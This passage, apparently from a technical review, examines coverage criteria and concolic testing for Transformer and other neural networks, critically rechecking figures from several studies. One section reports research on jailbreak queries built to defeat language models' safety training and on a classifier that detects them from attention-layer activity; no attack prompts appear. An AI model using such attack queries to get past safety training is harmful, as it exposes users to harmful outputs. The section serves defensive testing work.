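The shorter suite finds fewer failures, even though a larger share of its tests fail. BERT's failure rate before filtering averaged about 30% across the 23 types, or roughly 450 failures in 1,500 tests. Removing 64% of the tests and raising the rate to 32% leaves about 170 failures. That may be acceptable if the discarded failures repeat the same fault, but the experiment didn't group failures by cause. Filtering also doesn't save any model runs the first time, because the tester has to run every test to measure its coverage. It saves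 work later, when someone reviews the tests by hand or runs the shorter suite again.

The masks made little difference. They improved the best-threshold results by 0.2 to 0.6 points but made RoBERTa's average result 0.75 points worse. The unmasked score doesn't require training an extra layer for each model and task, so a tester could reasonably start with it.

A second experiment measured how many tests the filter removes while keeping the full suite's coverage. The paper gives contradictory results for RoBERTa. According to a figure caption, the filter removed 29% of the tests at a threshold of 0 and 97% at a threshold of 0.1. The main text gives reductions of 71% and 3% for the same thresholds. The caption's numbers are more plausible, because a higher threshold should remove more tests.

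Sekhon and colleagues also used MNCOVER to compare three natural language inference test sets, which test whether a model can judge if one statement follows from another. The sets came from Dynabench, a benchmark in which people write examples to fool a model over successive rounds. On a large version of RoBERTa, coverage was 17.5% for the first round's test set, 18.2% for the first two combined, and 18.5% for all three. They attribute the low scores to the model's size, since about 1,000 samples per round leave most of it unexplored. But short texts and masks also lower the maximum possible score, and the small rise from adding the later rounds suggests that these limits matter.

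Finally, they used MNCOVER to select extra training data. A search applied random pairs of edits to training texts and kept the results that raised coverage while staying similar to the original. Retraining BERT with these texts gave almost the same accuracy as retraining it with an equal number of randomly selected ones:

| Task | No extra data | Random selection | MNCOVER selection | Texts added |
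|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.22% | 90.45% | 90.41% | 6,541 |
| Question pairs | 90.91% | 90.96% | 91.03% | 14,005 |

Coverage-guided selection was 0.04 points worse on one task and 0.07 points better on the other, so the small gains over no extra data probably came from having more data.

### Attention-specific criteria since MNCOVER

These experiments date from 2022 and used models from 2018 and 2019. Few attention-specific criteria have followed. In Guo and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to April 2025, MNCOVER is the only criterion designed for Transformers. The survey included preprints only if they had at least ten citations, so it may have missed some recent work.

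*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion that the survey doesn't include and tests Llama 2 and Vicuna, two decoder-only language models. Each of its four versions reduces every attention head's output vector to a single number, using the vector's mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided its entries are) or kurtosis (how extreme its outliers are). LeCov divides the range of that number into bins and records which bins the model reaches while generating its answer. The number of bins therefore doesn't depend on the length of the text, and the tester doesn't have to average over tokens.

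Reducing each output to one number loses a lot of information. Rearranging the entries of a vector leaves all four statistics unchanged, so the outputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) count as the same behavior even if the next layer treats them very differently. LeCov also doesn't measure the attention weights. Xie and colleagues give the length of a head's output in the 7-billion-parameter Llama as 4,096, which is the combined length for all 32 heads in a layer, so their units may be whole layers rather than heads.

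To check whether coverage scores change with the variety of the questions, Xie and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 tests from questions in one, two, three or all categories of a question-answering benchmark. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, going from one category to all of them raised kurtosis coverage from 18.3% to 29.3%, but raised mean coverage only from 8.0% to 9.4%. Coverage did not rise at every step, and on the 13-billion-parameter version, variance coverage fell from 7.5% with one category to 7.1% with two.

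Xie and colleagues also used each criterion to guide a search for untruthful or toxic answers. A simple neuron criterion, which counts neurons that exceed a threshold at any point during generation, was the most successful in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. In those six, it did better than the attention criteria, although they are the part of LeCov designed specifically for Transformers.

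*RACC* (2026) proposes higher-level coverage criteria for safety tests of language models. It extracts concepts related to harmful requests from the model's internal representations and bases the criteria on them. Harmless prompts are not supposed to raise the coverage score. These criteria suit tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they don't show which attention patterns the tests have exercised.

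Ren and colleagues left queries, keys and values out of their study but recommend that future criteria include them. A criterion based on queries and keys would measure attention before softmax, where two inputs can differ greatly even if their attention weights are nearly the same. In the two-token example from the first section, the first token's weight is 0.993 when the score gap is 5 and 0.99995 when it is 10. Ten equal bins from 0 to 1 would put both weights in the top bin, but bins for the score gap could separate the two inputs.

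## Checking whether higher coverage finds more failures

Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that a test suite with higher coverage is more likely to find failures. Guo and colleagues list this link among the field's open challenges. The link is hard to check because coverage also rises when a suite gets larger or its inputs get stranger, whether or not the model handles them correctly.

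### The dispute over image models

*DeepGauge* found some evidence in 2018 that adding adversarial images to a test suite raises its coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage makes an attack find more failures. They extended two gradient attacks, PGD and CW, with a term that rewards even activity across each layer's neurons, so that more neurons activate. They varied the settings to produce 2,095 test suites for eight fully connected and convolutional networks. Of their 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and attack success, and 33 showed a negative one. Test suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

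The extra term may explain part of this. An attack that must also spread activity across neurons has fewer ways to raise the loss, so it can fail more often even if coverage itself does no harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues present their result as a lack of correlation, not as proof that coverage is useless, but they warn against making coverage the goal of test generation.

### Adversarial texts and harmless edits

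Ren and colleagues studied the question on six Transformer language models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to LLaMA with 7 billion. They applied seven coverage criteria to six tasks. Four were classification tasks (news topics, film reviews, question pairs and natural language inference), and the other two were translation and summarization.

For classification, they began with 5,000 texts that the model labelled correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They then made two altered versions of this suite:

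- In the adversarial version, DeepWordBug, TextFooler or TextBugger (which combines character and word edits) changed each text until the model's label flipped.
- In the harmless version, similar character or word edits left the label unchanged.

In one question pair, changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's label unchanged, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it from "not equivalent" to "equivalent". If coverage responds to failures, adding adversarial texts like the second to the original test suite should raise coverage much more than adding harmless ones like the first.

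Without the harmless texts for comparison, some criteria look sensitive to failures. Adding TextFooler's output raised BERT's boundary coverage from 49.6% to 65.7%, for example. The comparison gives a different picture. These are the increases in percentage points, averaged over the models of each design:

| Criterion | Decoder-only, harmless | Decoder-only, adversarial | Encoder-only, harmless | Encoder-only, adversarial | Encoder-decoder, harmless | Encoder-decoder, adversarial |
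|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| k-multisection, 100 bins | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In decoder-only models, harmless texts raised boundary coverage 98% as much as adversarial texts did, and in the encoder-decoder design they raised it more than adversarial texts did. Across all criteria, the average advantage of adversarial texts was tiny. Ren and colleagues give it as 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in another, while the values in their table average 0.23 percentage points.

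Even this small advantage may not come from the failures. The adversarial and harmless edits were similar in type, but an attack keeps editing until the label flips, so adversarial texts may contain more edits. The extra edits could slightly raise coverage on their own.

Much of the increase in boundary coverage may come from adding more texts rather than from editing them. A suite as large as its reference set is expected to score 50%, about what the original suites scored. Doubling it with new, unaltered texts would raise the expected score to 67%, an increase of 17 points, compared with the 19 to 22 points added by the altered texts. A third version with 5,000 new, unaltered texts would have shown how much the edits contributed.

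### Significant differences that are too small to use

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples and ran paired t-tests, which check whether a difference is consistent across repetitions. In seven of the 33 combinations of model design and criterion setting, coverage was already too close to its maximum to test for a difference. In 16 of the other 26, adversarial texts raised coverage significantly more than harmless ones (p < 0.05). Chance alone would produce only one or two such results, so the difference between the two kinds of text is probably real.

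In encoder-only models, adding adversarial texts raised k-multisection coverage with 100 bins by 2.9 points, and adding harmless texts raised it by 2.8 points. The difference was consistent enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.031) but too small to use. A tester who sees coverage rise by 2.9 points can't tell whether the new tests contain 5,000 failures or none.

Neuron coverage in decoder-only models is the main exception. At a threshold of 0.75, it rose more than twice as much with adversarial texts. But the gap was only 0.2 points in the other two designs, so a tester would have to repeat the comparison on their own model before relying on it.

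### Scores that stop rising or fall

On BERT, 5,000 ordinary texts give 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so adversarial texts can add almost nothing. At 0.75, ordinary texts give 83.0% coverage, and adding adversarial texts raises it to between 85.2% and 86.4%, depending on the attack. Using more bins also lowers the starting k-multisection coverage, from 99.6% with ten bins to 93.0% with 100.

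A criterion can also be so fine that almost every query counts as new, whatever it contains. The top-k neuron patterns criterion, for example, counts the different combinations of most active neurons across the layers. Zhou and colleagues ran 1,500 ordinary queries through Llama-2 and got 1,500 different patterns in the attention layers, even though they recorded only the most active neuron in each layer. Adding 500 paraphrases of those queries raised the score by 33.0%, and adding 500 attack queries raised it by 33.3%.

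NLC, the covariance-based criterion, fell every time Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts. On BERT, it dropped from 0.193 to between 0.176 and 0.185. A test with typical outputs lowers the score. For one neuron with mean μ and variance σ² over n tests, a new output x lowers the variance if

(x − μ)² < σ² (n + 1)/n

With thousands of tests, this means any output within about one standard deviation of the mean. If the outputs follow a bell curve, about 68% of new ones will fall in that range. (Ren and colleagues print the fraction as n/(n + 1), but the difference is negligible for 5,000 tests.)

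NLC+, which keeps or skips each test depending on earlier tests, can still give a larger suite a lower score than a smaller one. The NLC+ score on Llama-2 was 0.557 for 2,500 texts from one class and 0.551 for 5,000 texts from the same class. Neither NLC nor NLC+ differed significantly between adversarial and harmless texts in any of the three designs.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage does better at telling a varied suite from a repetitive one. Ren and colleagues compared their 5,000 original texts with two repetitive suites, one of 5,000 texts and one larger, both made by repeatedly editing a small subset of the originals. The original suite should score highest, followed by the larger repetitive suite and then the smaller one.

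BERT's boundary coverage followed this order, with scores of 49.6%, 42.2% and 32.3%. Ren and colleagues report the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases. (One of the 26, NLC+ on T5, slightly breaks the order, since the original suite scored 0.479 and the larger repetitive suite 0.481.) Six of the seven reported exceptions involved NLC, NLC+ or neuron coverage at a low threshold. The order held in 18 of 22 translation and summarization cases. The larger repetitive suite usually scored below the original, so these criteria measure more than the number of tests.

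A second experiment compared coverage from 2,500 texts in one class, 5,000 texts in the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%. Doubling the number of texts from one class therefore added 1.4 percentage points, and replacing half of them with texts from a second class added another 12.3.

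A tester with labelled data can check the class balance by counting, so coverage is more useful for unlabelled data. The experiment also shows that a more varied suite does not necessarily find more failures. Coverage rose by 13.7 points, but the model classified every text in these three suites correctly.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

A weak signal could still help a search if the search uses it many times. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided versions, a variant that raised coverage joined the queue for further mutation. Alongside neuron and boundary coverage, they used a version of boundary coverage that counts only outputs above the reference range. The classification results were:

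| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | none |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Upper boundary only | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| An increase in any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria increased the share of adversarial texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial texts. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match the table. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts, which could easily be chance.

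The gain may come from accumulated edits rather than from coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided method mutates only the initial texts, whereas the guided search also mutates variants it has already changed. A heavily edited text is more likely to flip the label, sometimes because its meaning has changed. Accepting an increase in any of three criteria also puts more variants in the queue than a single criterion would, which could explain why the combination did best. A fairer comparison would have the unguided method put randomly chosen variants back in the queue at the same rate.

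The comparison also doesn't account for the extra 265 seconds. At the unguided success rate, about 2,870 more attempts would produce the missing 456 adversarial texts. Fitting them into that time requires about 11 attempts per second, which a small classifier on a graphics processor can easily exceed.

For translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a generated text matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with unguided mutation and 10.65% with mutation guided by all three criteria. The guidance added more than two hours of computing time.

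### Queries designed to defeat safety training

The strongest evidence in favour of coverage comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied attack queries designed to make a language model give harmful answers despite its safety training. They measured coverage for 1,500 ordinary queries, then added 500 queries of another kind. This table gives the relative increase in neuron coverage for the outputs of the attention layers:

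| Model | Safety training | Paraphrases of ordinary queries | Plain harmful requests | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | No | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | No | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Yes | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Suite size doesn't explain the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues kept the suite the same size by replacing 500 ordinary queries instead of adding 500, attack queries raised coverage by 10.7% on average, paraphrases lowered it by 4.0%, and plain harmful requests left it almost unchanged (−0.1%).

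These gaps are much larger than those in Ren's study, but they probably arise because the attack queries are unusual rather than because the model failed. Pythia-12B has no safety training to defeat, yet it had the largest increase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that attack queries often use unusual templates and instructions. They also grouped the queries by source, not by whether the model gave a harmful answer. Comparing the attack queries with harmless requests written in the same templates would help to separate the two explanations, as would comparing attack queries that succeeded with those the model refused.

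Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect attack queries from the number of active neurons in each attention layer. It averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models and several datasets. Its best result, 95.2%, was on OPT-125M, which has no safety training. The classifier can therefore recognize a type of query even when no safety failure occurs. On Pythia-12B, it wrongly flagged as attacks about 18% of the ordinary questions in a dataset it was not trained on.

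A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, caught only about 9% of the template-based attacks, so the attack queries were not simply improbable strings of words. The classifier caught 91% to 99% of these template-based attacks, but it had trained on attacks from the same collection.

Neuron coverage distinguished attack queries from ordinary ones better in attention layers than in feedforward layers, where attack queries raised it by only 3.0% on average. Saturation accounts for some of this difference. Ordinary queries already covered 93% of Pythia's feedforward neurons, so the score could rise by at most about 7.5%. But ordinary queries covered only 52% of Gemma's feedforward neurons, and attack queries still raised coverage by just 1.5%, compared with 10.1% in its attention layers.

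### Coverage of the inputs instead of the model

Black-box coverage divides the possible inputs into categories and measures how many of those categories a test suite includes. It needs no access to the model, and the score stays the same when developers retrain or replace the model. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl compared this approach with white-box criteria on nine image models. Their black-box criterion produced suites that matched the expected mix of inputs better than the white-box suites did and were nearly as good at revealing failures.

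Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024), in *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, applied the idea to a Transformer that identifies emotions in tweets. They assign an emotion to a sentence's verb, adjective, adverb and noun, then count the combinations that appear in the test suite. Their formula gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations for all four features. They count combinations of two or three features instead, which gives 216 pairs or 864 triples.

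They asked Claude 3 Opus, a language model, to write sentences for missing combinations, such as a sad verb with a joyful adverb. The results were:

| Features combined | Initial coverage | Average increase in coverage | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 62% | 14% | 94% | 88% |
| Three | 32% | 18% | 94% | 85% |

The coverage score for pairs can't exceed 76%, a limit the paper doesn't mention. The paper's definitions allow six emotion labels for nouns but only five for the other parts of speech, so only 165 of the 216 pairs are possible. If the 14% increase is in percentage points, the generated sentences reached that limit.

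The fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the new tests exposed faults. The labels treated as correct came from a weighted vote of six other emotion classifiers, so an "error" means that the tested model's label differed from the result of that vote. These classifiers were about 93% accurate on ordinary tweets, but the new sentences deliberately mixed emotions and may have had no single right answer. Karbasizadeh and colleagues also concede that the sentences for three features differ considerably from real ones. They did not test generated sentences that repeated combinations already in the suite, so the artificial writing, rather than the new combinations, could have caused the drop.

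### Uses for a coverage score

A coverage score can help a tester choose between two suites for the same model. If the suites are the same size and are scored with the same criterion, threshold and reference data, the higher score usually belongs to the more varied suite, as long as the scores are not close to the maximum. Boundary coverage and causality-aware coverage ranked the suites in the expected order in all of Ren's tests of variety, but causality-aware coverage takes a lot of computation. A tester can use such a comparison to check whether a new batch of tests mostly repeats old ones, or to choose a varied sample of unlabelled texts for people to label.

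Coverage scores from different models are not comparable. Byun and colleagues give the example of two networks that perform equally well, one using sigmoid functions and the other tanh. A sigmoid's output is always above 0, so with a threshold of 0, a single input covers every sigmoid neuron. A tanh neuron's output can be negative, so the same test suite may get a much lower score on the tanh network.

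A high coverage score doesn't justify ending the search for failures, because test suites without any failures can score almost as high as suites full of them. Results for attention weights could differ, since neither Ren's study nor Zhou's counted them. MNCOVER, by Sekhon and colleagues, does count attention weights, but its experiments did not include a comparison with harmless edits.

A tester can find likely failures better by labelling some examples. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts with about ten inputs that a language model handles correctly on a given task. It chooses more inputs for people to label, up to 500 in total, and records the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt. It then fits a set of overlapping clusters to the states of the inputs that passed. A new input whose state lies far from these clusters gets a high risk score before the model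 generates any output.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks, such as correcting spelling and repairing broken data files, with three open models. A failing input received a higher risk score than a passing one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. They also used the open models' scores to rank inputs for three commercial models. The 100 highest-scoring inputs contained 42.5 failures on average, while 100 random inputs contained 18.7. The clusters have to come from the same task as the inputs being scored. When Yoon and colleagues compared spelling inputs with passing inputs from a news-classification task, failures stood out much less clearly.

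## Generating failing inputs with a constraint solver

A concolic tester uses a solver to compute an input that takes a different path through the model's code, then runs the model to see whether the label changes. The first such tools were for networks with ReLUs, where the solver can work with exact linear formulas. Later tools cover other layers, including attention, but they approximate some of the model's calculations.

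### DeepConcolic and networks with ReLUs

Sun and colleagues' tool from 2018, DeepConcolic, generates tests to increase coverage. When the goal is to activate more neurons, it works as follows:

1. It runs the existing tests and picks the inactive neuron that comes closest to switching on, along with the test that brought it there.
2. It writes linear constraints that keep every ReLU in the earlier layers in its current state and switch the chosen neuron on.
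3. It uses linear programming to find the input that satisfies these constraints with the smallest change.
4. It adds the new input to the test suite and repeats the process.

Suppose a network has two neurons in its first layer, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), followed by c = ReLU(a − b − 0.5). At x = 0.4, a is 0.4, b is 0.6 and the sum inside c's ReLU is −0.7, so c is off. While x is between 0 and 1, both first-layer neurons stay active and the sum is x − (1 − x) − 0.5, or 2x − 1.5. The nearest input to 0.4 at which c switches on is therefore x = 0.75.

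DeepConcolic checks for label changes only after it has built its test suite. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, its tests activated 97.6% of the neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 85.0% of those in a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 13.9% of the digit tests and 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 tests were adversarial examples. When the tool could change up to 100 pixels by any amount, the shares were 0.5% and 5.6%. High coverage therefore didn't reliably produce many failures, and the share of failures depended heavily on how the perturbations were limited.

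The linear constraints are exact because a network becomes a linear function once the state of every ReLU is fixed. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues point out that linear programming doesn't apply to networks with tanh or sigmoid functions, or to very large ones, so they added a gradient-based search for those cases. Linear programming doesn't apply to attention either, because attention contains a smooth softmax and multiplies quantities that depend on the input.

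### PyCT and its extension to more layers

PyCT is a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs, so it does not require a model to use ReLUs. It replaces selected numbers in the input with objects that hold both a value and a formula, and it redefines Python's arithmetic so that each operation updates both. For example, if an input x is 1, then x + 1 evaluates to the pair (2, x + 1). When the program reaches an `if` statement that depends on x, PyCT follows the branch that the current value selects and saves the other branch for the solver.

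*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extended PyCT to convolutional networks and to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of earlier steps. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. Machine learning libraries compute these layers with matrix operations that PyCT can't follow, so Yu and colleagues rewrote them as Python loops over single numbers.

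Smooth functions such as tanh have no branches, so Yu and colleagues added some. Their tanh code checks whether its input is 0, at least 3 or at most −3, and then applies the same formula in every case. The checks don't affect the model's output, but they give the solver conditions to negate.

They also added a check before each exponential, because PyCT replaces the result of an exponential with a plain number and loses the formula behind it. For an input h between 0 and 1, the code checks that

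1 + h < eʰ < 1 + 2h

In the example, h = 1.028 + 0.1x and the starting input is x = −0.8, so h is 0.948 and eʰ is about 2.58. PyCT treats 2.58 as a constant but keeps the formula for h on either side, so the condition becomes 0.79 < h < 1.58. Negating it while keeping h between 0 and 1 requires h to be at most 0.79, so x must be about −2.38 or lower. The check makes the solver look for a substantially different input, although the boundary at 0.79 has no special meaning in the model.

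Yu and colleagues tested four digit classifiers on 100 images each. They started with one pixel per image and increased the number in stages up to 32 when the search failed. The time limit for each attempt was 30 minutes for convolutional networks and an hour for recurrent ones. They chose the pixels either at random or with SHAP, a method explained below that estimates how much each input contributes to the prediction. These are the shares of images with a label flip:

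| Model | Parameters | One pixel, chosen with SHAP | Up to 32 pixels, chosen with SHAP | Up to 32 pixels, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 678 | 4% | 53% | 6% |
| Larger convolutional network | 2,418 | 1% | 73% | 3% |
| Simple recurrent network | 2,282 | 1% | 62% | 12% |
| LSTM | 3,050 | 1% | 60% | 2% |

The choice of pixels matters, and so does the order in which PyCT sends constraints to the solver. The results above come from a queue, which takes the oldest constraints first. A stack, which takes the newest first, raised the success rate on the smallest network from 53% to 87% but lowered it on the LSTM from 60% to 4%.

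PyCT also flipped 83% of an LSTM's stock-trading predictions by changing a single value in a 20-day series. Some of the flipped predictions may be correct, because changing one price can also change the correct answer, which in this dataset is "sell" after three consecutive days of rising prices and "buy" after three days of falling prices.

The method failed on a larger LSTM, a film-review classifier with 53,301 parameters that receives each review as 16,000 numbers. PyCT found no label flips within an hour per review. Yu and colleagues then gave it 12 hours for each of seven reviews. With one number marked as changeable, a single run of the model took an average of 890 seconds. With ten, it took 20,798 seconds, nearly six hours. With 100, PyCT didn't complete a single run in 12 hours.

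For two of the seven reviews, PyCT solved every constraint for the one number it could change and found no value that flipped the classification. This does not prove robustness, because PyCT replaced the exponentials with constants and could have missed inputs that the real model would classify differently.

### Attention written as loops and comparisons

Hong and colleagues extended PyCT to attention in 2025 and revised their study in 2026. Their plain-Python version of attention lets PyCT update a formula at every step, but it is slow. With n tokens and keys of length d, each head takes about n²d multiplications to calculate the scores and about as many again to combine the values. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, these two steps alone would take about 302 million multiplications, and PyCT would have to update a formula for every one that involves the changed input.

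Almost all the branches come from the search for each row's maximum, which takes n − 1 comparisons for a row of n scores.

PyCT records a comparison only if it depends on the part of the input that the test may change. Suppose that part is a single token. In the first attention layer, all the scores in that token's row depend on the change, because its query has changed. Every other row has only one such score, which uses the changed token's key. In a head with 16 tokens, PyCT may therefore record as few as 30 of the 240 comparisons. By the second attention layer, the change has spread to every token, so all 240 comparisons depend on it, and their formulas include the calculations from the first layer.

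PyCT again replaces each exponential with its current value, so the attention weights are constants in the solver's formulas. The attention code has no equivalent of Yu and colleagues' extra check before each exponential. Verifiers instead calculate bounds on softmax that hold for a whole range of inputs.

Treating the attention weights as constants keeps the formulas manageable. With one unknown, the head's output is linear in that unknown, because each value vector is linear and its attention weight is constant. The scores in the next attention layer are then quadratic in the unknown.

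The search follows the concolic loop described in the first section. The tool sends the waiting set of constraints with the highest priority to the solver, and if that set has no solution, it tries the next one. It runs the original model on any solution and stops if the label has changed. This rerun ensures that every flip the tool reports is real, even if the approximation of softmax is poor, but it can't recover flips that the solver missed.

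### One attention head with one unknown

Hong and colleagues' toy model from the second section has the tokens v and 1, and v starts at 2. Each row needs only one comparison. Leaving out the common factor of 1/√2, the scores are:

| Row | Score for token 1 | Score for token 2 | Scores at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 | 27 and 18 |
| Token 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 | 18 and 12 |

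At v = 2, the first score is the larger one in both rows. The tool records two conditions:

- row one: 3v² + 6v + 3 ≥ 6v + 6, which simplifies to v² ≥ 1
- row two: 6v + 6 ≥ 12, which simplifies to v ≥ 1

To reverse the second comparison, the tool keeps the first condition, that v is at least 1 or at most −1, and adds the condition 12 > 6v + 6, which simplifies to v < 1. Both conditions hold only when v is −1 or less.

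The solver returns v = −3, which satisfies both constraints. The scores become 12 and −12 in the first row and −12 and 12 in the second. The second token now attends to itself instead of to the first token, and the predicted class changes.

This example also shows how inaccurate the solver's formulas can be. At v = 2, the attention weights are 0.998 and 0.002 in the first row and 0.986 and 0.014 in the second. With these weights held constant, the layer's outputs after the output projection are:

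- token 1: 2.994v + 4.006
- token 2: 2.958v + 4.042

At v = −3, the formulas give −4.98 for the first token and −4.83 for the second. The first token's real output is close, at −5.00, because the first token still attends almost entirely to itself. The second token's real output is 7.00, because its attention has moved to a token with a positive value while the solver's formula still uses the old weights.

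The error does no harm here because the model has only one attention layer and the tool checks the label on the real model. In a deeper model, the tool would use these inaccurate outputs to write constraints for the next layer. A solution to those constraints might not take the intended path, and the solver could reject a path that the real model can take.

The toy problem does not limit the size of v. If v were a colour value between 0 and 1, the solver could not return −3, and no value in that range would satisfy both conditions. The tool could still reverse the first row's comparison, which requires v to be between −1 and 1.

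### First results on Fashion-MNIST

In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested two Transformers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, allowing an hour per image. On the one-layer model, which had 8,747 parameters, the tool changed the model's label for 67 of 100 images by altering one pixel, compared with 65 for a plain queue. The tool needed half as many iterations as the queue for a successful attack, and its average time was 1,031 seconds, compared with 1,272 for the queue.

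Allowing changes to two pixels produced few additional successes. The tool flipped the label on 6 of 31 images with two pixels, and the plain queue flipped it on 1 of 33. Allowing more pixels to change makes more failures possible, but it also gives the solver more unknowns and harder formulas.

The second model had two attention layers and 103,795 parameters. Its constraints could exceed a gigabyte, so Hong and colleagues tried two ways to keep the search from stalling. One took constraints from earlier layers first, and the other abandoned any constraint that took more than 30 seconds to build. They describe both methods as helping to maintain steady progress, but the plain queue flipped 11 of 29 labels, compared with 8 for the version that favoured earlier layers and 7 for the version with the 30-second limit.

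### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The 2026 revision of the study moves to colour images. Hong and colleagues tested three small Transformers and two convolutional networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a time limit of 900 seconds. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the tool could change one of these 3,072 input coordinates.

For comparison, they ran differential evolution, a black-box search that keeps a set of candidate changes, combines them to make new ones and retains those that work best. The numbers of images with a label flip were:

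| Model | Concolic testing | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|
| First Transformer | 46 | 4 |
| Second Transformer | 54 | 8 |
| Third Transformer | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 | 75 | 33 |

Concolic testing found more flips on every model, and the gaps are far too large to be chance. The whole tool worked much better than this black-box search under these conditions, but the solver may not account for the entire difference, because the concolic tool also has access to the model's internals and uses SHAP to choose which coordinate to change.

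Hong and colleagues addressed part of this problem by trying random values at the position SHAP chose. These values produced flips on only 1% to 5% of the images. A good choice of position alone is therefore not enough, and the solver helps find the right value.

A stronger baseline would test every possible value. In an 8-bit image, each colour value has 255 alternatives, so checking all 3,072 positions one at a time takes 783,360 runs of the model. Finishing within 900 seconds would require about 870 runs per second, which is realistic for a very small Transformer on a graphics processor. The result would also be exact for 8-bit images, so it would show how many possible flips the concolic tool had missed.

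The exhaustive method becomes impractical when several coordinates can change. Even two coordinates allow more than 300 billion possible changes per image. A solver could be more useful in such cases, but the Fashion-MNIST results with two pixels were weak.

The CIFAR-10 success rates include images that the models had already misclassified, so they count changed predictions, not new errors.

The largest of the three Transformers had about 397,000 parameters. DeiT-S, the vision Transformer in Bai and colleagues' comparison, has about 55 times as many. Nothing in the results of Hong and colleagues or Yu and colleagues suggests that the method would scale to that size. Each additional layer makes the formulas longer, and plain Python is much slower than the matrix operations it replaces.

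### How much the SHAP ordering helps

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. An input's share is the average difference it makes when added to each possible combination of the other inputs. Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither of two inputs, 2 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 10 with both. Adding the first input raises the output by 2 when the second is absent and by 6 when it is present, so its share is 4. The second input's share is 6, the average of 4 and 8. For a large model, calculating every combination would take too long, so SHAP tools use approximations.

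Hong and colleagues apply SHAP inside the model as well as to its inputs. They treat the neurons in one layer as inputs to the rest of the network and estimate how much each one affects the outputs. The tool scores each branch by averaging these estimates over the neurons associated with it, then tries the highest-scoring branches first.

For attention, this ranking is fairly coarse. The code associates every comparison in the search for a row's maximum with the same set of positions, so all of those comparisons get the same score. The ranking can place one row above another, but it can't show which token in the row would be the most useful new maximum. The score also averages the size of a neuron's effect over all the outputs, so a high score doesn't mean that reversing the branch would favour a different class.

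In the revised study's comparison of search orders, SHAP-based ordering found flips for 60 images, only four more than a plain queue. Ordering the constraints by path length alone also found 60. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer SHAP scores to path length, which takes almost no computation.

The time limit also excludes the SHAP calculation, which the tool finishes before the search. A fair comparison would count that time or give the other methods the same extra time. The same applies to the faster successes on Fashion-MNIST.

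In the 2025 study, SHAP ordering looked more useful on a convolutional digit classifier. With changes to at most eight pixels, it found flips on 39 of 99 images, compared with 15 for a plain queue. Each ReLU branch belongs to a single neuron, so SHAP scores can separate these branches more finely than they can separate comparisons in an attention row. That may explain the larger benefit, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

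Hong and colleagues also used SHAP to look for neurons that the 39 successful attacks had in common. In each layer, they marked up to 20% of the neurons as critical for each adversarial image. Of 4,430 neurons, 245 were critical in more than half of the images. They interpret this as shared decision logic behind the attacks. However, they did not repeat the calculation for ordinary images, so these neurons may simply be important for most predictions. The network was also convolutional, so the finding provides no evidence about attention.

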